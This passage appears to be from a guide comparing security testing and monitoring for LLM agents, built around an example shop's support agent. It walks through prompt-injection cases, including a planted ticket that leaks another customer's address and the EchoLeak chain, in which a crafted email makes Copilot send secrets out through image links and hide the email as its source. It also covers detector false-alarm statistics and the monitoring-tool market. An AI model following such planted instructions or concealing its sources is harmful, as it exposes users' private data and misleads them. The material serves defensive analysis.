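If the detector caught every attack, the share of alerts that are real attacks would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%. If it instead mistakenly flagged only 0.1% of normal requests, that share would rise to about 9%. The share also depends heavily on how common attacks are, and 1 in 10,000 is only an assumption. If 1 in 1,000 requests were attacks, the original detector's share would also be about 9%.

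The calculation treats each request as one check. If the shop runs six checks per ticket, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 6% of normal tickets will trigger at least one, and a guardrail that blocks on any flag would block those tickets.

Axelsson described this base-rate problem for network intrusion detection in 2000. The problem still tends to be hidden in tests of detectors for hijacked agents, because attacks are overrepresented in them. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven published evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, a far larger share than is likely in most applications.

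### Ways to get fewer false alerts

Monitoring tools can group related flags into one alert. Datadog's AI Guard, for example, can create an alert, called a signal, after several denials from the same service in a short time. This reduces how much people have to read, but it doesn't necessarily separate attacks from mistakes. At a million requests a day, or about 694 a minute, the detector in the worked example would raise about seven false flags a minute, so a rule that counts denials for the whole service would fire almost constantly.

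Grouping flags by customer can reduce false alerts. Suppose the 100 attacks come from five people who try 20 times each, while 333,300 ordinary customers send three requests each. The shop raises an alert only when one customer collects three flags. The five attackers will almost certainly reach that threshold. If the false flags are independent, an ordinary customer has a one-in-a-million chance of getting three, so the rule should produce fewer than one false alert a day.

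In practice, false flags are rarely independent. If one customer in a thousand has an email signature that always triggers the detector, the rule adds 333 false alerts, and the share of alerts that are real attacks falls to about 1.5%. The shop can recognise a repeated signature and exclude it. The rule also misses an attacker who succeeds with a single ticket, so it helps find persistent attackers but doesn't replace a check before each refund.

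A second stage examines only the requests that the first has flagged. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real attacks and 2% of the false alarms from the worked example. About 85 attacks and 200 normal requests remain, so 30% of the alerts are real. The second stage can use a slower and more expensive model because it reads only about 1% of the traffic. But the system now catches about 85% of attacks instead of 95%.

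The gain depends on the two stages making different mistakes. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) shows that when two stages are independent, their effects on the odds of an attack multiply. In this example, the first stage multiplies the odds by 95 (0.95 divided by 0.01) and the second by 45 (0.90 divided by 0.02). If both stages misread the same requests, the second factor is much smaller. A customer who pastes in a scam email and asks whether the shop sent it may confuse both a small classifier and a large language model. If the second stage kept half of the false alarms instead of 2%, only 1.7% of the alerts would be real. A check that compares the order's owner with the ticket's sender uses different evidence, so its mistakes should overlap less with those of a detector that reads text.

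The first stage can flag more requests if it passes them to a second stage instead of refusing them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on jailbreak defences for Claude models, uses this design. Together with other optimisations, it reduced computation to less than a fifth of what a single large classifier needs. How many requests to pass on depends on the budget. In a similar pipeline, *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) found that sending more uncertain cases to the second stage raised the cost but reduced the number of missed attacks.

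Checking fewer requests can also help. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on scams, suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. Suppose only 10,000 of the million requests lead to a refund or to the release of an address, and all 100 attacks are among them. The detector from the worked example then raises 95 real alerts and 99 false ones, so almost half are real. But with this approach the shop would miss attacks with other aims, such as planting an instruction in the agent's memory for later.

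### What detectors achieved in recent tests

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen injection detectors on the kind of text an agent reads. Without using a language model, Liu replayed the correct tool calls from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. This first run contained no attacks, so every flag was a false alarm. Liu then inserted attacks from public collections into the data and repeated the calls.

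The table shows six of the detectors. The false-alarm columns use each detector's default setting. For the last two columns, Liu adjusted each detector until it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless outputs.

| Detector | Harmless τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks with a false alarm | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 66.9% | 80.3% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
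| Prismor | 46.2% | 67.7% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| PIGuard | 11.0% | 20.9% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.7% | 1.6% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard gave its maximum score to a bank tool's harmless message that a password had been updated. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of business emails, but performance on ordinary writing was a poor guide to false alarms on the agent benchmarks. Detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other, but their ranking by attacks caught changed much more. PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks on a third benchmark, BIPIA, and had been trained partly on material from that benchmark. Liu concludes that detectors work best on text that resembles their training data.

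Two detectors in this table flagged none of τ-bench's 1,533 harmless outputs, but if each output counts as an independent trial, their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.2%, or 2,000 false alerts per million requests. Liu set the thresholds on the same outputs used in the test and included no attackers who adapt, and both choices favour the detectors. The test also left out closed commercial products such as AI Guard.

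Detectors can also wrongly flag customers who write about security. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that did very well on ordinary test data but wrongly flagged 31% of harmless prompts about subjects such as system prompts and security. They chose those prompts to be difficult, so 31% isn't an estimate for normal traffic. Stricter thresholds helped only partly, because the detector was confident about many of its mistakes. At the chosen threshold, 89% of its alerts would be correct if one prompt in ten were an attack, but only 7% if one in a thousand were.

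Abbasi and colleagues studied detectors that score an agent's finished trace. One caught 77% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flagged 19% of the others. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, of which about 15 would be real. When the researchers hid all the tool names to simulate tools the detector hadn't seen before, the false-alarm rate rose to 66%. The shop should therefore recheck its alert thresholds whenever it gives the agent a new tool.

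They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, it recognised hijacked agents much better than detectors trained on another benchmark, AgentDrift. Its usefulness depended on the model behind it and on the traffic it monitored. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a 2% attack rate, about 32% of its alerts would be real attacks on AgentDojo, but only 5% on AgentDrift.

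These differences are a good reason for the shop to run a detector in monitor-only mode on its own traffic before letting it block anything. People can read a sample of the alerts to estimate how many are false. Sampling is impractical for missed attacks because they are so rare among unflagged requests. In the worked example, the detector misses five attacks among 989,906 unflagged requests, so a reviewer would have to read about 200,000 of them, on average, to find one. To estimate how often the detector misses attacks, the shop has to send it known ones.

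## Which faults testing finds, which monitoring finds, and which escape both

A tester can discover the missing ownership check in the shop's order tool by exploiting it in a copy of the application. Somebody can also discover it by noticing the trace left when a customer exploits it in the live application.

### One fault, two discoveries

In the test, Ana's planted ticket gets the agent to email Carl's order to her in three of ten attempts. An engineer can repeat the attack until a fix stops it, and no real customer has lost anything.

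The order tool has the same fault in production from the first day, but every trace is correct as long as customers ask only about their own orders. When a hidden line gets customer 310 the address of customer 845, every step in the trace succeeds, just as it would for a legitimate question about a late parcel.

The shop could wait a long time for that trace. Suppose it gets 200 tickets a day, one in 10,000 contains this attack, and three in ten attacks work. There is then a 58% chance that the first 90 days bring no leak at all, while ten test tickets have a 97% chance of producing at least one:

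```
no leak in 90 days           = (1 - 0.0001 × 0.3)^(200 × 90) = 0.58
a success in ten test tickets = 1 - 0.7^10                    = 0.97
```

Three quiet months would therefore be weak evidence that the order tool is safe. Real attacks are also less evenly spaced than this, because someone who succeeds once may try again the same evening and tell others.

Monitoring can sometimes warn the developers before any harm occurs. The shop should expect about two attacks over those 90 days, and most attacks fail. If a detector flagged a failed attack, the developers would have a chance to find the fault before an attack succeeds, provided they distinguished that alert from false ones.

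The test shows only that the leak is possible. If the agent has been live since spring and the tester finds the fault in October, the shop also needs to know whether anyone has exploited it and which customers to warn. It may be able to learn this from stored traces, but not by repeating the attack.

| | Security testing | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the traffic | The tester | Users, and anyone whose text the agent reads |
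| What a finding establishes | The attack can work | Someone tried it, or it worked |
| Harm before discovery | None outside the test copy | None if the attempt fails or a guardrail stops it; otherwise at least one victim |
| Rare attacks | The tester can send them as often as necessary, but has to think of them | They appear only if someone sends them |
| Knowledge of real use | The tester's assumptions | Direct, as far as the records go |
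| Changes in the model, data or tools | No information until the next test | Changes in ordinary behaviour may show; changes in resistance to attack mostly don't |

### Where each has the advantage

Testing is better than monitoring at finding cross-customer access because the tester decides in advance which customer owns which data. OWASP advises testers who query the document index with different customers' credentials to confirm first that someone with permission can retrieve the document. Otherwise, they could mistake the failure of a badly worded query for working access control.

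A tester can also change permissions partway through a test. If the shop moves a clerk out of the refunds team, the document index may keep serving her the team's files from a cache. In production, those requests would look the same as the ones she made legitimately last month.

Testing is also better than monitoring at finding unsafe tools. A refund tool with no upper limit behaves correctly as long as customers ask for what they paid, but a tester who asks for ten times the price will expose the fault.

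Monitoring does better than testing at catching attacks that began after the last test. Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) that criminals are developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents, and a test suite written last spring won't include the attacks those tools produce. If forty tickets arrive one morning with the same odd paragraph below the signature, the shop can recognise a campaign before anyone has published a description of it.

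Customers also do things that testers don't expect. A tester working from a description of the support agent will write tickets about parcels and refunds, while real customers paste in card numbers, passwords and photographs of their passports. Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the 2026 OWASP list describes leaks in which users enter private data by accident and the application later exposes it. The shop can test for such leaks once it knows that customers do this, but it will probably learn that from real tickets.

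The company that hosts the model may update it while the shop's code stays the same. Suppose the agent used to look up one order per ticket and, after an update, starts fetching the customer's whole order history. A graph of tool calls per ticket would show the change within a day. But if the new version also obeys hidden instructions twice as often, the graph may not change, because hardly any tickets contain them.

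### Faults that both can miss

Testing and monitoring miss the same faults when developers base both on the same idea of what is forbidden. Suppose the shop adds the ownership check but makes an exception for gifts, so that anyone who gives the order number and the buyer's surname can ask where a parcel is going. A man looking for his former partner finds an order number in an email account they once shared, and the agent tells him her new address. His request contains no hidden instruction to detect, and the agent has followed the shop's rule. A grader applying that rule would pass the reply, and an alert with the same exception would not fire. Unless someone questions the gift rule itself, the shop might learn of the fault only when the woman complains.

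Attacks that unfold slowly can escape for a different reason. An attacker might use a ticket in March to get the agent to save a false note about refunds in its memory, and the note might cause a wrong payment in April. Testers who restore the copy after every attack, which normally keeps their findings separate, would erase the note before it did damage. An evaluator that scores one trace at a time would score two tickets that each look unremarkable, and by April the shop may have deleted the first trace. To catch this attack, testers would have to keep the memory across some series of tickets. Matsuzaki points out that attackers can also split an instruction across several documents, so a test that plants only one document could miss the attack.

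An attack can also escape both testing and monitoring because its text looks like ordinary office work. The researchers who found EchoLeak deliberately wrote their email that way.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the security start-up Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could steal this information by sending an employee a single email. Microsoft's advisory credits one of its own employees as well as Aim's researchers. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives Aim's account of the attack:

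1. The attacker sends a long email that repeats the same instructions under headings such as employee onboarding and leave of absence. This makes Copilot likely to retrieve part of it for many different questions.
2. An employee asks Copilot about one of these subjects, and Copilot reads the email together with internal material.
3. Following the instructions, Copilot puts the most sensitive information it has into the web address of an image and includes the image in its answer.
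4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the address, with the secret in it, to the attacker's server.

The attack got past several defences. A classifier for injected instructions let the email through because it was worded as a message to the employee and never mentioned an AI. Copilot removed links to outside sites, but it didn't recognise links written with the address on a separate line. The page accepted images only from a list of approved sites, but one of those sites, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch any outside address on request. The email also contained an instruction never to refer to it, which kept Copilot from naming it as a source.

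Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June 2025, after fixing the service. It rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. A copy of the advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives "No" under "Exploited" and tells customers they don't need to do anything. The public record, in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that also lists no exploitation. The advisory doesn't describe which records Microsoft searched or how far back they went, so it doesn't rule out a theft that went undetected.

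Aim's research was a security test, although outsiders ran it on a product already in use. Whether Microsoft could have found the flaw before release is a matter of judgement. A scan that typed jailbreaks into Copilot's chat window would almost certainly have missed it, because the attack depended on an email, a retrieval step and a browser. Testing the parts separately would have had a much better chance. The link filter is ordinary code, so a tester who tried every way of writing a link would have found the gap without using a model. A reviewer of the approved image sites could have checked whether any of them fetched outside addresses.

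Microsoft also had an earlier warning. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in the same product, reported in February 2024 and fixed that July. A malicious email could make Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, though the victim still had to click it. After that report, it would have been reasonable to test every route by which an outside address could get into an answer. Putting the whole EchoLeak chain together was harder. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Fortune that his team spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot (Goldman, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, 2025). Microsoft's own testers might have needed less time because they would have known how the product worked.

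Monitors had less evidence to examine. If only the researchers sent such an email, there was no theft to find. If a criminal had sent one, the employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image, according to *EchoLeak*, an academic case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). The employer's network log might have shown only a browser contacting Microsoft Teams, which is routine in an office that uses it. Microsoft was better placed to detect the theft because it ran the service. A rule that compared image addresses in Copilot's answers with the internal text Copilot had just read could probably have caught the theft, even though the email looked harmless. To prevent the theft, the rule would have had to run before the answer reached the browser.

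Ravia instead recommends guardrails that detect requests in outside messages for information from beyond those messages. This is sensible, but Aim sold such guardrails, and they may also flag an honest email in which a supplier asks an employee to look something up.

Customers may see even less when the data leaves from the provider's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Hidden text in an email could make the agent collect private data from a Gmail inbox and visit an attacker's web address with the data attached. OpenAI's service made that visit, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have had no record of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The paper doesn't treat the flaw as evidence of attacks on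 real victims.

### A missing check in Instagram's account recovery

On 5 June 2026, Meta wrote to Nebraska's attorney general that outsiders had exploited a vulnerability in an AI-assisted system that helps people recover their Instagram accounts. The company discovered the problem on 31 May, according to the letter (*Incident Notification*, 2026). Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* lists 20,225 people affected.

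The fault was much like the one in the shop's order tool. When someone asked for a password reset, the system was supposed to check that the email address they gave belonged to the account. Because of a bug, it skipped this check and sent the link to whatever address they gave. Meta blamed "a separate code path" and said the tool itself "worked properly", according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026).

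Some reports put more of the blame on the AI. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* calls the attack a prompt injection, because a chatbot that could change account details followed a stranger's request. In Meta's explanation, though, nobody had to override the chatbot's instructions. Either way, the fix is a check in ordinary code that the chatbot can't skip.

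A simple test would very probably have found this. A tester with two accounts could have asked for a reset of one and given the email address of the other. The test would have had to use the same code path as real requests, since the bug was in that path. When Meta launched its AI support assistant in March, it said that it was "rigorously testing" such systems, but that general statement doesn't establish whether anyone ran this test.

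Meta's filing dates the incident to 17 April, more than six weeks before the company says it found the fault. In a trace, each takeover could have looked like a successful password reset, which is what the tool was for. An alert comparing the new email address with the one on file would have exposed the first takeover, but a developer who thought of that comparison could have put it in the recovery code and prevented the takeover. Without the comparison, monitoring would have had to rely on indirect signs, such as a rise in resets sent to unfamiliar addresses or in complaints from locked-out users.

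It isn't clear what alerted Meta. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for the attack began to spread on Telegram on 31 May, the date Meta gives for discovering the fault. This suggests that publicity exposed it, but The Decoder reported an emergency fix on 29 May, two days before Meta's date. Records were clearly useful afterwards, when Meta invalidated the reset links from the faulty process and required extra authentication for accounts that might have been affected. Both steps would have been difficult without knowing which links the tool had sent.

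### Can either one replace the other?

Relying on monitoring instead of prior testing is reasonable for mistakes that the shop can undo, such as recommending the wrong size of shoe, which the customer can send back. Real attackers try things that testers don't imagine, and a team that can repair its agent within an hour may lose little by learning from them. But a quick repair doesn't undo harm such as a leaked address. The team may also find the fault late. In the Instagram case, attackers could use the fault for weeks before the company found it.

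A guardrail that blocks attacks partly meets this objection, because it can stop the first attempt. But the team has to send the guardrail known attacks to find out whether it works. OWASP's testing guide also tells testers to verify that an agent under attack can't suppress or alter its own logs. So a team that relies on monitoring still needs some security testing.

Thorough testing can nearly replace monitoring for one well-defined fault. Once the order tool refuses every request from someone who doesn't own the order, the shop has little reason to watch for that leak, except to notice if a later change removes the check. Testing can't replace monitoring more generally, because testers can only send attacks they have thought of, and a pass applies only to those attacks and that version of the agent.

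A fault can also remain open long after it is found. Microsoft knew about EchoLeak from January 2025. Gruss told Fortune that the company attempted a fix in April and discovered further problems in May, so the flaw remained open for months after the researchers had proved that it could be exploited. More testing during that time could show whether a proposed fix worked, but only records of real use could show whether someone else had discovered the same attack.

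## Why many monitoring tools leave security testing out

The shop's monitoring tool already stores the agent's traces and scores, but some competitors of monitoring vendors tell buyers that it won't also send the hostile tickets. *Top 6 AI Testing Platforms for All-in-One Evals, Observability, and Red Teaming* compares six products for 2026 and reports that Arize, LangSmith and Langfuse, which all record and score what an application does, have no native red-teaming. Jeffrey Ip, who wrote the comparison, co-founded Confident AI, which sells a product that combines monitoring, quality evaluation and red-teaming, and he ranks that product first.

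His method favoured this result, because two of his six criteria were how many of those three kinds of check a product covers and how easily findings pass between them. Openlayer's *10 best LLM observability tools to know in February 2026* (2026) has a similar weakness, since it ranks Openlayer first. Its text also lists Arize as having guardrails but no complete library of prebuilt tests, while its table lists the library but no guardrails. Neither company includes the other in its comparison.

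The vendors' own documentation is better evidence, but the answer depends on what "native" means.

### What the vendors document

Braintrust, whose product stores test cases and compares versions of an application, is the most explicit about what it leaves out. It states in *LLM red teaming* (2026) that it "does not generate attacks, simulate adversaries, or scan an application endpoint". Customers get attacks from their own testers, consultancies, past incidents or free scanners such as garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo. Braintrust then reruns the confirmed attacks after each change.

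Arize offers a form of red-teaming. In Arize AI's *LLM Red Teaming*, the user writes and uploads hostile prompts and runs the application on them, and a language model judges the replies. In the company's example, one version of an application passes 90% of the tests and a newer version passes only 70%. The monitoring part of Arize AI's documentation already included these instructions in 2025. Ip is therefore right about Arize only if "native" means that the vendor supplies the attacks.

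The shop's developers would have to write every ticket themselves. They would also need to change Arize's sample judge, which reads the prompt, the expected behaviour and the reply but not the tool calls. Without that change, the judge would pass an agent that looked up Carl's order for Ana and then sent her a harmless email.

Arize can also record an outside scanner's work. Arize AI's *Trace Red Teaming Agent (Microsoft Foundry)* explains how to use Arize with a Microsoft scanner built on PyRIT. The scanner sends the attacks, and Arize stores the traces. By default, the scanner covers violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, with ten prompts for each. None of these categories includes asking for a stranger's order. In Arize's sample code, the function that connects the scanner to the application calls the model but never returns its reply, so a team that copied it unchanged would give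 the scanner nothing to grade.

Langfuse's security guide and LangSmith's guide to evaluators describe how to score traces for leaks and injections, but not how to generate attacks. Langfuse and LangChain, the company behind LangSmith, both have tutorials on running simulated users against an application. An older LangChain tutorial supplies a fixed set of red-teaming cases for an imaginary airline's chatbot. These cases would not help the shop much, but they show that LangSmith can run hostile tests when somebody provides them.

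Datadog detects attacks on live traffic and scans source code, but its documentation for these products doesn't describe a tool that attacks a customer's application. *Evaluating our AI Guard application to improve quality and control cost*, by Mola, Guo and Potts, describes how Datadog's own security engineers staged prompt injections, indirect data leaks and unsafe tool use. They combined these with anonymised traces from Datadog's own agents to train and test AI Guard. Datadog sells this guardrail to customers, but as far as the documentation shows, it doesn't sell the attacks used to train and test it.

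The table covers eight products, with documentation from August to November 2026 where a date appears.

| Product | Generates attacks against a target | Connects to an outside scanner | Detects attacks on live traffic | Scans code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langfuse (September) | Not found in the documentation | Not found in the documentation | Scores traces afterwards; outside libraries do the blocking | Not found in the documentation |
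| LangSmith (November) | Not found in the documentation | Not found in the documentation | Scores traces for leaks and injections | Not found in the documentation |
| Arize AX (August) | No, the user supplies the attacks | Yes, Microsoft's | Guardrails listed in the 2025 documentation | Not found in the documentation |
| Datadog (November) | Not found in the documentation | Not found in the documentation | Yes, and can block them | Yes |
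| Braintrust (August) | No | Not directly; users bring in confirmed findings | Not found in the documentation | Not found in the documentation |
| W&B Weave | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| MLflow | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Confident AI (Ip's account) | Yes, on the Enterprise plan | Not checked | Alerts when a known attack pattern recurs | Not checked |

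"Not found in the documentation" is weaker than "no", because a vendor may offer the feature in another product. For example, Openlayer lists no prebuilt test library for IBM's watsonx.governance, but IBM documents a red-teaming command in watsonx Orchestrate, its platform for agents. Openlayer also reports that MLflow has no prebuilt security tests, but a competitor's statement from February isn't enough to justify a "no" in that cell.

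These comparisons also go out of date quickly. Ip writes that Langfuse has no built-in evaluation metrics, but on 24 August Annabell (2026) announced ready-made evaluators in *Create evaluators from templates*. Openlayer wrote in February that LangSmith had no real-time protection against leaks of personal data, but in May Janicki (2026) introduced a gateway in *LangSmith LLM Gateway* that removes personal data from requests before they reach the model. If that gateway removed addresses, it could keep Carl's address out of an email to Ana, but it would also stop the agent from confirming Ana's own address.

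The claim is therefore right about Braintrust, and the documentation for Langfuse, LangSmith and Datadog doesn't contradict it, provided it means only that these products don't generate attacks. But it is wrong about monitoring tools in general, because LangWatch sells one with an attacker that pursues a goal, such as extracting the system prompt, over many turns of conversation. LangWatch's evaluators can also score production traces in real time.

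### Why the gap exists

Braintrust leaves attack generation to red teamers and dedicated tools but doesn't explain why. When people suggest reasons for this omission and similar ones in other products, they usually mix documented facts with guesses about motives.

In tracing, the application sends its spans to the monitoring tool, and the tool doesn't send requests. This may be why many monitoring tools don't include attacks, but the inference is weak because several of their vendors also provide code that sends test inputs to an application. LangWatch's attacker takes the place of its simulated user and runs in the same loop with the same judge. A vendor that has already built a simulated user can add a basic simulated attacker with little extra work.

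Many of these tools also grew out of performance monitoring or experiment tracking. Ip describes Arize as an extension of an older product for monitoring machine-learning models, and Openlayer traces MLflow back to experiment tracking. The effect of these histories on today's products is an inference. A monitoring background can't be the whole explanation, because Braintrust centres on evaluation before release and still has no attack generator. It fits better with the features some vendors have added, such as Datadog's guardrail and LangSmith's gateway, which both act on live traffic that these companies already handled.

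The difference in buyers has more support. Datadog markets its observability product to developers and researchers, and AI Guard to security teams. Ip says the choice to buy a dedicated security product depends on the "buying center", meaning the department that runs the programme. He recommends specialists such as Mindgard or HiddenLayer if the security department is in charge and engineers already have their own tools. These statements show that vendors sell to two groups, but it is still an inference that monitoring firms leave out security testing for this reason. Datadog is a partial counterexample because it already sells to both.

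Prices may also give monitoring vendors little reason to add testing. Confident AI charges $1 per gigabyte-month for observability. LangChain's *Manage evaluators* warns that scoring a trace can move it to a longer storage period, which costs more. Suppose a trace takes up 50 kilobytes and an application receives a million requests a day. At Confident AI's rate, storing the traces for a month would bring in far more than storing those from one scan of 1,600 tickets:

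```
30 days of live traffic = 30,000,000 × 50 kB = 1,500 GB, or $1,500 a month
one scan                =      1,600 × 50 kB =  0.08 GB, or $0.08 a month
```

The storage price is public, but its effect on product decisions is an inference. Vendors can also charge separately for testing. Confident AI limits red-teaming to its Enterprise plan, and Promptfoo caps monthly probes in its free edition. Pricing by storage may explain why a vendor doesn't include testing for free, but not why it wouldn't sell testing at all.

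Testing also requires more access and upkeep than monitoring. An application needs little more than a key and a project name to send traces to Arize. Arize's sample code for running Microsoft's scanner also needs details of the customer's Azure account and a function that can call the application. An agent with working tools also needs a safe copy to test on, as the shop's does. Attack libraries go stale unless somebody maintains them, and Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), which lists ten open-source tools as of 9 November, shows that maintenance is uneven. Promptfoo and garak had both published releases in October, but promptmap's code had not changed since December 2025, nor FuzzyAI's since February. DeepTeam, which Ip created, had not had a release for almost a year, although its developers were still changing the code in October. No vendor gives this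 extra work as a reason for leaving security testing out.

Side effects and cost are also documented risks of testing, and a monitoring vendor might not want to be responsible for a refund that its scanner triggered. LangWatch tells customers to attack only agents they own or have permission to test, and OpenAI has a similar rule for its service. The idea that these risks deter other vendors is again an inference. A vendor can also pass much of the responsibility to customers by having them run the scanner on their own machines and pay for the model calls, as Promptfoo does.

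The most convincing of these reasons are the difference in buyers and the cost of maintaining attacks. They would also explain why a monitoring firm might prefer to connect to someone else's scanner, as Arize does. The fact that these tools only receive records is probably not the main obstacle, because it would also have made it hard for vendors to run simulated users, which they already do.

### When separate tools are better

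Ip concedes that a combined product gives up some depth, because a dedicated red-teaming vendor will always offer more in its own field. His product has more than 20 attack methods, while Dreadnode, a specialist, has more than 70 attack strategies and 600 transformations, according to Agent Security Index. Vendors count these differently, and the transformations wouldn't help the shop if nobody had written an attack on its refund tool. A better test of depth is whether the scanner can hide an instruction in a help article, wait for the agent to retrieve it, and then check the refund records.

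Independence is a stronger argument for separate tools. A company that sells both the attacks and the filter can tune the filter to its own attacks, so its customers see excellent results that are little evidence of how well the filter stops other attacks. This can happen without bad faith. The PIGuard detector, for example, did much better on a benchmark that had supplied part of its training material than on the others.

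The vendor also has a reason to recommend its own product as the fix. Palo Alto Networks says in *How AI Red Teaming Evolves with the Agentic Attack Surface* that it matches each finding to settings in Prisma AIRS, its runtime protection product. This could help a team that needs to stop an attack the same day. But if the finding is that the shop's agent emailed Carl's order to Ana, the proper fix is an ownership check in the order tool, which no filter setting can provide.

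An outside tester has less reason to overlook a weak defence. Milliman, a consulting firm, describes how another company, DeepKeep, attacked an agent that Milliman had developed. The exercise showed that attackers could bypass a guardrail. The shop could hire such a tester regardless of which monitoring tool it used.

Free scanners also make it cheaper to use separate tools for monitoring and security testing. According to Agent Security Index, Promptfoo's free edition allows 10,000 probes a month. If each attempt counts as one probe, that covers six of the 1,600-ticket scans described earlier, though the shop would still pay for the model calls. Promptfoo has a guide to testing applications built with LangChain's framework, so a team that uses LangSmith for monitoring doesn't have to wait for LangChain to build a scanner. Someone still has to connect the scanner to the application, and Braintrust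 advises teams to review a scanner's results before a release depends on them.

### When a combined product is better

The main drawback of separate tools is that findings may never reach the people who can act on them. Ip describes a jailbreak that stays in a PDF no engineer reads. Braintrust gives the example of a report with twelve successful attacks, of which engineers fix eight and managers accept the risk of the other four. Months later, somebody shortening the system prompt deletes a sentence without knowing that it was one of the fixes, and the fault is still marked as closed in the report.

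These examples are believable, but they are illustrations rather than measurements, and both companies sell products meant to solve the problem. Ip also imagines an incident in which three teams search three tools for the same leaked document name and take two days to agree on a fix, but he gives no data on how long the same incident would take on a combined platform.

Braintrust's remedy also shows that the attack generator and the test records don't have to belong to the same product, as long as the engineers receive each confirmed attack in a form they can rerun.

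Separate tools can also use different definitions of failure. Suppose the shop's scanner counts any mention of another customer's surname as a leak, while its monitoring tool looks for a full address. An email with the surname but no full address would fail the security test but raise no alert in production. Ip argues that a combined product avoids this by using the same definition in testing and production.

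Some monitoring tools offer this without generating attacks. LangChain lets a team attach one evaluator to both its test cases and its production traces, so an edit to the evaluator applies to both. Teams still need to check what each score means, because "true" in LangSmith's security templates means that the evaluator found a problem, while in most of the quality templates it means that the answer passed. If the shop's release gate treated every "true" as a pass, it would let through the versions that leak addresses.

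A mistake in a shared definition, such as the shop's exception for gifts, can also affect both kinds of check. An outside tester who writes her own rules might question the exception. It makes sense for the shop to use the same definitions in both checks when they are easy to verify, such as whether the order belongs to the ticket's sender, and to have somebody else challenge its policies.

Even Confident AI's combined product leaves out one of the four kinds of check. Ip says teams that need to block prompt injections as they arrive typically add a separate guardrail. His company's cheaper plans, which start at $19.99 per user a month, also leave out red-teaming, so the shop would have to find a scanner elsewhere if it chose one of them, as it would with Langfuse.

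A free scanner and an existing monitoring tool are probably enough for a small team whose developers also run the security tests, because the person who finds a fault often also fixes it. A combined product is more useful to a large company where security staff and engineers use different systems and rarely see each other's results.

### Who is buying the testing companies

Several security-testing companies have found buyers since late 2025. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to buy Promptfoo and add its tests to Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and running agents. Frontier would test agents for prompt injection, data leaks and misuse of tools, and its reports would help organisations document the tests and track changes over time. OpenAI promised to continue Promptfoo's open-source project. The purchase was then still subject to closing conditions, but Agent Security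 Index lists Promptfoo as part of OpenAI in November. OpenAI now offers a managed red-teaming service to enterprise customers and directs others to the open-source program.

Red Hat, which sells enterprise software platforms, bought Chatterbox Labs and built a test harness around garak. It released the harness as a technology preview, so customers can try it before it is finished. The table lists three other deals, with the status Agent Security Index reported for each on 9 November 2026.

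| Testing company | Buyer | Buyer's main business | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | AI models and agents | Announced 9 March 2026; now part of OpenAI |
| Chatterbox Labs | Red Hat | Enterprise software platforms | Bought |
| SPLX | Zscaler | Security | Announced 3 November 2025 |
| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | Software platform for Python and AI | Announced 4 August 2026 |
| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | Security | Agreement signed 3 November 2026; not yet closed |

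Agent Security Index lists Zscaler as the owner of SPLX and Anaconda as the owner of Enkrypt AI, but it gives only the dates on which they announced the deals, which don't prove that either sale has closed.

None of the five buyers sells LLM monitoring as its main business. Two are security firms and three provide models or platforms on which customers build software. This fits the idea that testing and monitoring are separate markets, and gives some support to the explanation based on buyers. But it is weak evidence about monitoring firms' plans, because five deals are a small sample and a list of acquisitions leaves out firms that build their own scanners.

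Some monitoring firms are adding pre-release testing to their products. According to Observer's *A.I. Agent Architect Harrison Chase Wants Companies to Own Their Intelligence* (2026), LangChain announced a new version of LangSmith Engine in September that adds automated testing before deployment and tries out proposed fixes. Observer doesn't mention hostile inputs. Unless the tests include some, they evaluate quality rather than security, and the claim about LangSmith still holds. But a product that already generates tests, runs them and checks the fixes would need only a set of attacks to do much of what a scanner does.

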